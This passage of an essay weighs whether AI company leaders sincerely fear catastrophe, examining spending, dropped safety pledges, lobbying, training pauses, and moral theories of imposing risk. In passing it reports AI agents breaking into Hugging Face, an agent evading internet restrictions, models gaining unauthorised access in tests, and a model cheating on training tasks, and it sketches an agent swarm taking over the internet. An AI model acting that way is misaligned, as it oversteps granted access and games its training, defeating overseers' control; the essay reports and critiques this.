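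He also calls the leaders duplicitous because some executives, including Musk, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and none of them paused. The charge is fair against Musk, who was starting xAI at the time. But the letter asked everyone to pause, so signing it didn't commit anyone to pausing alone, and neither Altman nor Amodei signed it.

The heads of the largest technology firms have mostly played the danger down, which is the bigger problem for the marketing reading. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, told the New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven. These men had at least as much to gain from AI as Altman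 and Amodei did, and they had excellent marketing departments, so they would have used fear if it sold AI.

Marketing helps to explain why the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to warn people about AI, but not why they have continued. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, which already had customers, a start-up in 2015 or 2021 needed attention, recruits and money from donors who were themselves worried about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that calling AI a world-ending issue could bring a talented executive tens of millions of dollars in 2015. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer need to frighten anyone to raise money, and doing so now hurts the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who "seem baffled" that the public now takes them at their word.

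Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" in a November 2025 interview. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that some of Anthropic's concerns "just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future. He was right that some could be verified, and the break-ins by AI agents the following summer added to them. But the dispute is about extinction rather than whether models sometimes misbehave in tests. The extinction risk is one of the concerns that depend on the future, so his answer on it amounts to asking for trust.

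### Why the same conduct can fit different beliefs

An outsider could watch two AI chief executives for a year and see them make the same decisions, even if only one of them believed that AI might cause human extinction. The one who believed it might worry deeply and think his company was more careful than its rivals. The other might dismiss the risk but know that many of the best engineers believe in it and that a model that misbehaves will lose customers. Both would then have reason to train the strongest models they can, hire safety researchers, publish test results and tell Congress that AI needs oversight.

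Competition causes much of the overlap in conduct between executives who fear catastrophe and those who don't. A frightened executive would most like every company to slow down. The worst option for him is to slow down alone, because less careful rivals would take the lead, so he races too unless he can rely on the others to slow down. Musk described this position in June 2025. He said he had been "dragging my feet on AI" until he realised that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

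According to a magazine profile reproduced by Readwise, Anthropic also raced to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to keep up with competitors, while Amodei closed an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the model tended to cheat on its training tasks, which the company "did not detect until late in training".

Even the decision to build a bigger model has a safety explanation. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to the most advanced models. The founders concluded that Anthropic needed to build such models itself, which takes a great deal of money. The Vox reporter observed that one could find this "more than a little self-serving". That is a fair criticism, but a self-serving argument can still be true, and the founders would have made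 this one whether or not they believed it.

A company's releases, hiring and general support for safety are weak evidence of whether its executives believe the risk of catastrophe is serious. An executive who believes it and one who doesn't should behave differently when caution is expensive, when nobody is watching, or when someone offers them an enforceable rule that would slow every company, including their own.

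### Spending and promises

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, which is one of an AI company's largest costs. About 6% of the computing that it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reads the 12% as something else, AI's share of all the research computing, but a Bloomberg report agrees with Soni.)

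Anthropic, then, used more than fifteen hours of computing on other research for every hour on safety. This ratio is limited evidence of what its leaders believe, though safety's share looks low for people who fear extinction. The figure covers only one week, and it may understate safety research because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The share also doesn't measure the total effort on safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, according to the company, safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. A team of fifty people studying how a model reasons might use less computing than one large training run.

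The decision to publish the figure may be better evidence of the leaders' beliefs than the figure itself. CBS News reported that Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI, a more flattering number to publish if the company had wanted only to advertise its caution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company expected its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated a slower pace. A sincere leader in a race would say this, but it is also a convenient excuse.

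OpenAI made a larger promise and had more trouble keeping it. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped to lead that work, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. If Leike's account is accurate, the company's leaders were much less willing to commit resources to safety than their promise suggested.

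Leike and Coxon both gave up senior or lucrative jobs, which is strong evidence that they believed what they said. It is weaker evidence of what their former bosses believed. Leike describes leaders who cared less about the danger than they claimed, while Coxon describes leaders who fear it more than they admit. Amodei himself left OpenAI with six colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to develop AI more safely. That was a bigger gamble than it looks now that Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable companies.

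Anthropic's best-known promise was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more powerful models. The company pledged to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

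This is the best single piece of evidence for the marketing reading. The pledge had helped Anthropic present itself as the careful company, and Anthropic abandoned it as the race became closer. The change can also fit the sincere reading, because someone who thinks rivals are more dangerous has a reason not to let them overtake. But that reason was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. At best, its leaders wrongly expected other companies and governments to follow their example.

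Anthropic has replaced the pledge with public goals and regular risk reports. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 risk report that covers AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

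In August Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed running those exchanges over eleven months without the filters. The lapse is weak evidence about what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a sincere leader can run a careless company. It does count against the claim that Anthropic's care makes up for the danger of its work.

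### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but many AI employees own shares in their companies that could lose value if a government used such tools.

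By 19 August, Siegler (2026) was wondering in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* whether the frontier AI companies had already "sort of paused". He compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

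1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which lets outsiders monitor the race but does not slow it. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His support for the plan is therefore weaker evidence of what he believes about the risk, because he was not offering to give up Anthropic's position.

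Karpf doubts that the evaluators would restrain anyone. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors matter because the government requires them and can fine the bank. He asks who would pay evaluators who lack that backing. If people invested in Anthropic paid them the same salaries as its own staff, he argues, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

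Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported the essay. Musk said, "Dario is right." Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, while Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that these events took nine hours in all. Some later reports date the statements to October, but Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, covered the essay and the responses of Altman and Musk on 12 September.

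The leaders agreed on the goal but disagreed about who should enforce it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman and Huang argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

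The industry as a whole did not slow its releases. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Neither release broke a promise, since nobody had promised to stop. However, OpenAI shelved a model planned for October, and Anthropic later pushed back its own schedule. When Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November, eleven weeks after the first, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

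### Lobbying for and against binding rules

A leader who fears catastrophe but won't slow down alone should want a law that binds everyone. The leaders have been asking for such laws since Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license powerful models. But supporting regulation in general is easier than supporting a particular bill.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that failed to. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

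OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, a reasonable position that sincere people hold. The position was also convenient, because no federal law was close to passing. OpenAI had asked for oversight and then opposed the country's most serious attempt to provide it. This counts against the sincere reading in Altman's case, though not conclusively. Anthropic's lukewarm support counts slightly in favour of the sincere reading in its case.

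By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more regulation. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the goal of making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits and let the government block the training or release of a model. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The White House had been working on a milder framework that would give officials up to 30 days to review a model before its wider release, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

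Sacks objects that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and assessments while start-ups can't. That is true of most regulation, so there is good reason to look at which companies each proposal would burden. The 60-to-90-day wait is the hardest to explain as an attack on small rivals, because it would hit companies that use their own models to build better ones, and Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and a rule that slows everyone helps keep the leader in front.

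Trump's hostility also made the proposals safer to make in one respect, because a company risks little by asking for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass. But asking repeatedly, against the wishes of a president who has called the danger a hoax, could hurt a business that depends on the government's goodwill. On balance, Amodei's support for binding rules is moderate evidence that he means what he says. The other leaders have offered less evidence of this kind. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Both ideas would be drastic if enforced, but they are much vaguer than a waiting period that a regulator could check.

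### Pauses that cost something

OpenAI halted more work in 2026 than any other company. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, and it again paused training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

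The pauses must have been expensive, but they followed accidents. Any company whose software had broken into someone else's computers would stop to check it, whatever its chief executive thought about extinction. The pauses therefore fit the hedging reading about as well as the sincere one. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a model it had been preparing to sell. But corporate customers might sue over a model that acts outside its instructions, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve it.

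Anthropic also paused external tests of its models' hacking abilities after the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. For several weeks it paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for completing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes earlier measures, which are more interesting because the company took them before the accidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features.

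The work shows that Anthropic's leaders took the loss of control over their models seriously, since a purely cynical company would have kept those engineers on products. It doesn't show that they expect the loss of control to end in extinction. Anthropic also had reason to look careful when it published this account on 31 August, and the measures served its business, because models that cheat are less useful to customers and thieves who stole Claude could sell it.

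The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to explain without some real fear. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next flagship model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted stronger safeguards and a better-aligned model before training began. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

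Two facts weaken this evidence too. Anthropic continued smaller experiments, so it will recover some of the lost time. Staff had also been pressing for caution. According to the Axios article, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A chief executive who did not share their fears might still have agreed to a delay to keep those employees from leaving.

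The timing was also convenient for Anthropic, which had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81.3 billion, so the announcement came too late to lower the price of the offering. Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic did not delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of his fear than the first six weeks, because each further week gives competitors more time to catch up.

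## Whether a sincere estimate makes development wrong

Even if Amodei and the other AI leaders who give high estimates of catastrophe sincerely believe them, it may not follow that developing AI is wrong. Many people would say it does, since nobody should build something he thinks may well end in catastrophe. But people put strangers at risk all the time, by driving, running factories and prescribing drugs, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say when this is wrong. Philosophers also distinguish between whether an act is wrong and whether the person who did it is to blame, a distinction an angry critic may not make.

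### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman asks how ignorance affects what we ought to do. He uses an example adapted from Frank Jackson and retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book. Jill, a doctor, must choose among three drugs for John's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him. Jill believes that drug B would be best, but the available evidence favours drug C. She ought to give him A if what she ought to do depends on the facts, and B if it depends on her beliefs. Zimmerman thinks it depends on her evidence, so she ought to give him C.

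Another version of the example explains why he doesn't go by the facts. This time Jill knows that one drug will partly cure John. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Surely she ought to choose the partial cure, even though she knows it is not the best drug. For someone who thinks that building superintelligence at full speed will lead either to paradise or to extinction, building it more slowly may be like the partial cure.

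Judging decisions by the facts would also make terrible ones right when they happen to turn out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If nobody reinforces it and it holds, we would have to say that leaving it alone was the right decision.

If Zimmerman is right, a leader's own estimate does not settle what he ought to do. If he believes the risk is 25% but the evidence supports only 2%, his obligations depend on the 2%. On this view, leaders who dismiss the danger have much the same obligations as those who warn about it, because they have much the same evidence. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) challenged Zimmerman's theory. Zimmerman revised it in response but still bases obligation on evidence, according to the review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical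 Reviews.

Blame is more closely tied to belief than wrongness is. Zimmerman argues that someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if he is to blame for not realising it. In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan (2009) go further, arguing that what a person deserves depends on the risks he believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them, not on how things turn out. According to Simons in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, their view is that a driver who speeds round a blind bend deserves the same punishment whether he kills the people in an oncoming car, just misses them or meets no car at all. So a leader who believed there was a 25% risk of catastrophe and had no good reason to take it would be just as culpable if AI turned out to be harmless.

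The theory is more lenient towards AI leaders than it first appears, because culpability also depends on their reasons. *Results don't Matter* (Ferzan and Alexander, 2011) describes a culpable person as one who chooses to risk harm "for insufficient reasons". A leader who sincerely expects his company to save more lives than it endangers has a sufficient reason given what he believes, even if he is mistaken. Alexander and Ferzan would instruct a jury to count in a person's favour any justifying reason he was aware of, whether or not it motivated him. Even if Karpf is right that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, Amodei could therefore escape blame if he knew of a good enough reason to build AI.

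Alexander and Ferzan also think that nobody is culpable for a risk he believes he fully controls. A driver who approaches a bend too fast, but is sure he can stop in time, is not yet culpable. An AI leader might offer the same defense for a model that his staff can still switch off. But Anthropic has told investors that its models may improve faster than its safeguards, so its leaders can hardly claim to believe they have complete control.

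### Weighing the expected harm

Whether a leader's reasons are good enough depends on what can justify exposing other people to risk. The simplest method of weighing this is to multiply each possible harm or benefit by its probability and add up the results. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible futures, in each of which either everybody dies or nobody does. A 1.7% chance, the estimate from giving experts and superforecasters equal weight, still amounts to about 140 million expected deaths.

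The benefits count as well, and they could be enormous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the average person has 40 years left to live and that safe AI would add 10 healthy years. If the chance of extinction is 10%, building AI changes the average person's expected lifespan by

0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 40 = +5 years.

At 25%, the change is

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 years.

On these figures, gains and losses balance at a 20% chance of extinction, so a leader would be right to build AI if the chance were 10% and wrong if it were 25%. But if safe AI would add 20 years of life instead of 10, even a 25% risk would be worth taking. Deciding whether development is wrong therefore requires an estimate of the benefits as well as of catastrophe, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to overestimate the benefits.

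This calculation compares building AI now with never building it, but people could also build it later. If waiting ten years cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would avoid 664 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, 150 million people would die because of the delay, so waiting would clearly be better. But if ten more years of safety work cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, waiting would avoid just 83 million expected deaths, fewer than the 150 million it would cause.

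Taking future generations into account makes waiting the better choice, because they lose little if AI arrives ten years late but lose everything if humanity dies out. The promise of great benefits is therefore a much better argument for building AI eventually than for building it this decade.

Some philosophers object to this kind of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second involves half as many expected deaths, so anyone who simply minimises expected deaths has to choose it, although it seems reasonable to be especially wary of large disasters. The same arithmetic makes a 10% chance of extinction exactly as bad as the certain death of 830 million people. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths should want a lower risk than these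 calculations allow.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Adding up gains and losses can also let small benefits to many people outweigh the death of one. T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, rules this out. In his view, an act is right only if we can justify it to every individual, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. None of the others has a claim as strong as Ann's, so we ought to save her.

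Contractualists accept only personal reasons, such as what a person stands to lose, and not appeals to the value of the world as a whole. They would therefore reject one unusual defence of AI, that human extinction might be acceptable if better minds replaced us. The website If Anyone Builds It quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs killing us all and asked "is it so bad?" According to the same site, Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over human extinction and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Even if such minds would make the universe better, that would not justify creating them to a person who would have to die to make room for them.

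Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If we judge by the outcome, we should choose the first vaccine, because about a thousand children will die if we choose the second, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had.

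Frick thinks we should choose the second vaccine, because it is the better bet for every child before anyone knows who will be unlucky. If a life in full health is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of full health, so it is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. We could tell any child, including those who later die, that we did what was best for her at the time. Scanlon used to judge by outcomes but has changed his position, and he credits Frick's argument.

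Frick's test for AI is whether building it is a good bet for each person. The table shows the change in expected years of life for people of different ages, again assuming that safe AI adds 10 years to everyone's life.

| Chance of extinction | Girl of 10, with 70 years left | Average person, with 40 years left | Man of 80, with 8 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2 | +5 | +8.2 |
| 15% | −2 | +2.5 | +7.3 |
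| 25% | −10 | −2.5 | +5.5 |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, building AI is a good bet for everyone, although slower development might be a better one for the girl. At 15%, it is still a good bet on average, but the girl can object that it is a bad one for her. If nobody builds AI, the old man can make the same kind of objection, and his is stronger if only expected years of life matter. The girl can reply that the company would be exposing her to a risk of death, but only failing to give him extra years. Most people think this difference matters a great deal, and I side with the girl.

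Rüger rejects Frick's test because it makes too much depend on whether we know who the victim is. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at Zeta, whose box won't stop the bullet, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will save their lives but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, letting the villain shoot at it gives each hostage a 25-in-26 chance of full health, for an expected well-being of about 9.62. Letting him shoot at the other 25 gives each hostage about 9.52. Frick's test now favours letting one hostage die, although only our knowledge has changed.

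This is a serious objection when AI might kill some people and spare the rest, as in a pandemic that terrorists plan with a chatbot's help. It is weaker for extinction, because everyone would be a victim and nobody would be in Zeta's position. But judging by outcomes also works badly for extinction, because a single 10% gamble with everybody's life will probably kill nobody, unlike a million separate gambles. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. That seems sensible for a company that is sure to cause some small harms and might cause an enormous one.

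Contractualists also have trouble justifying the protection of future generations. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which argues for giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, points out that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of ever existing. That person's claim to be saved from extinction is therefore very weak, and contractualists don't add such claims together. They can take the ten-year-old's complaint seriously but must nearly ignore her great-grandchildren, which is hard to accept if extinction is so terrible partly because nobody comes afterwards.

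### A right not to be put at risk

Some people would object even to a bet in their favour, because nobody asked them. McCarthy observes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that we may impose some risks on a person only with her consent, and others without it. It is hard to say which risks require consent. Robert Nozick asked how likely a violation of someone's rights must be before imposing that risk itself violates them. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. But a cut-off looks arbitrary, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

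A 10% risk of death would surely exceed any cut-off people could agree on. Nozick's puzzle helps AI leaders only if the true risk is tiny or their own company adds very little to it.

McCarthy's solution is that we do have a right against being put at risk, but that others may often override it if they compensate us. According to *Morality and Risk*, an important form of compensation is a promise to pay for the harm if it happens. This works well for careful drivers with insurance. But nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a much smaller catastrophe. A company that cannot pay for the harm it risks therefore needs some other justification.

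*Imposing risk* (Oberdiek, 2017) defends a right against risk by appealing to autonomy, a person's freedom to plan her own life. It compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe paths. A reviewer for Jotwell finds this unconvincing as a general account of how risk limits people. The objection is plausible, because a woman who never learns of the traps may live exactly as she would have without them. But the comparison fits the risk of extinction better than most risks, because that risk leaves her no safe path at all.

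*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains that Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. So the public's complaint would not depend on Amodei's 25% estimate. It would be just as strong against a developer who thinks the danger is nonsense, provided a reasonable person would take it seriously.

I think Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* offers the most useful test. Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he thinks society may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving passes this test because drivers endanger one another and, in exchange, each of them gets to drive. The test allows the risks that make ordinary life possible, but it doesn't allow every risk whose benefits outweigh its harms on average.

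AI development does badly on this test. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in Anthropic, and she imposes no comparable risk in return. She might gain a great deal if AI leads to a cure for malaria, but nobody has guaranteed her a share. Anthropic's duty to weigh the benefit of humanity gives her no say over the risk and no claim on the profits. Governments could make the exchange fairer by taxing the companies and spreading the gains, but they would still have to show that the gains were worth the danger to her.

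### If we stop, others will carry on

So far I have treated the whole danger of AI as if one company created it. A leader can reply that the public would face nearly the same danger without his company, or a worse one. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) likewise argues that developers with better intentions should not hold back too much, because they counterbalance the systems of less well-intentioned organisations.

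The stakes of this argument are easy to underestimate. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 10% if the company carries on. If closing it would lower the chance to 9.5%, the company accounts for

(0.100 − 0.095) × 8.3 billion = 41.5 million expected deaths.

If closing the company would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 10.5%, staying open prevents 41.5 million expected deaths. Running the company would be one of the best things anyone has ever done if it lowered the chance by half a percentage point, and one of the worst if it raised the chance by that much. No one can measure such a small difference, and a slight change of wording in the surveys moved the estimates by ten times as much.

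A leader doesn't have to be certain that he is making things better. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that staying open lowers the risk by half a point and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, he expects to save

0.6 × 41.5 million − 0.4 × 41.5 million = 8.3 million lives.

But if the two percentages are reversed, he expects to cause 8.3 million deaths. A man who will become a billionaire if he stays is poorly placed to judge whether a probability is 60% or 40%. His financial interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to judge the matter, though it doesn't prove his answer wrong.

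Many leaders could say that their company makes no real difference. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this excuse with an example. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit takes one bowl. Later, out of guilt, each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice losing one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that we must count tiny harms as fractions of the total, not as zero. A company that raises the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point still adds 830,000 expected deaths.

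Glover's bandits each take something, so his story doesn't cover a company whose rivals would do the same work in its place. Derek Parfit dealt with that kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

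Suppose there are five frontier developers. If any one of them closed, the chance of extinction would fall from 10% to 9.9%, but if all five closed, it would fall to 1%. Together the five companies account for nine percentage points of risk, or 747 million expected deaths, but their individual contributions add up to only half a point. If each company considers only the difference it makes alone, none takes responsibility for the other eight and a half points.

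Parfit's argument works well against a company that only adds one more competitor. It is less effective against a company that makes the others safer, just as a doctor who joins a gang of poisoners to dilute the poison differs morally from the rest because he reduces the harm. The argument still implies that a leader who relies on the replacement defence should be willing to stop if the others stop, and should work hard for an agreement that would let them all do so. Amodei's proposals for binding rules are a partial step towards such an agreement. A leader who says he can't stop alone but lobbies against rules that would stop everyone has a much weaker excuse.

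Every competitor can make the same argument, and Altman, Amodei and Musk have all made some version of it, but they can't all be more careful than their rivals. Each new company has also given its rivals another reason to hurry. So founding Anthropic may not have made the world safer, even if closing it now would make the world more dangerous.

The replacement defence also can't justify everything a company does after deciding to stay open. Its leader can keep it open while delaying a model, moving staff to safety work or forgoing some revenue. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that these options exist. If Anthropic would influence its rivals just as much at a slower pace, the defence doesn't justify going faster.

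### Compton's limit

Scientists have faced a choice like this before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and burn the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who led part of the American bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he had decided not to go ahead if the calculations put the chance above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945.

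The story may not be accurate. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and Hans Bethe, who had done some of the early calculations, later insisted that the reaction was impossible and that nobody had ever found such odds. If Bethe was right, Compton's figure reflects his attitude to risk rather than the physics. His attitude still matters, because setting a limit on acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to change that limit later.

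With today's population, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 25,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk is more than 33,000 times as large. Even the half a percentage point contributed by the single company in the example above is more than 1,600 times Compton's limit.

Compton had a stronger version of the replacement defence than any AI company has, because he believed he was racing Nazi Germany. Yet Buck quoted him as saying that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. A defender of AI development could answer that stopping would not have helped if the Germans had gone on to build the bomb and ignite the atmosphere themselves. That is true, but people in a race tend to overestimate how close their rivals are. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and it had surrendered before the test.

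*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* draws the same parallel with the wartime physicists but denies that AGI is comparable to the bomb, because it could be "a massive boon for humanity". The benefits may well justify a higher limit than Compton's. They would have to justify one tens of thousands of times higher, though, and the people at risk would still have no say in setting it. (Compton didn't ask them either.)

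Another difference is that the physicists could calculate the risk, whereas AI developers have no theory that would let an honest person put it as low as three in a million. They can't meet Compton's limit at present, but that hardly counts in their favour. An engineer who can't work out whether a bridge will stand isn't allowed to use a lower standard. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

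*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the booster rockets' supplier had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman the real figure was nearer 1 in 100.

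Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark for AI that could threaten the whole human species. Aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk. That bound is about thirty times stricter than Compton's limit, and a 10% chance of extinction is a million times higher than the bound.

A limit this strict could be self-defeating if refusing to build AI were dangerous too. If safe AI would cut the risk of extinction from pandemics and nuclear war by two percentage points, it would be foolish to reject it over a one-in-a-million risk. We should therefore compare the total risk with AI and without it. Price also discusses the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if somebody claimed the possible disaster was big enough. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

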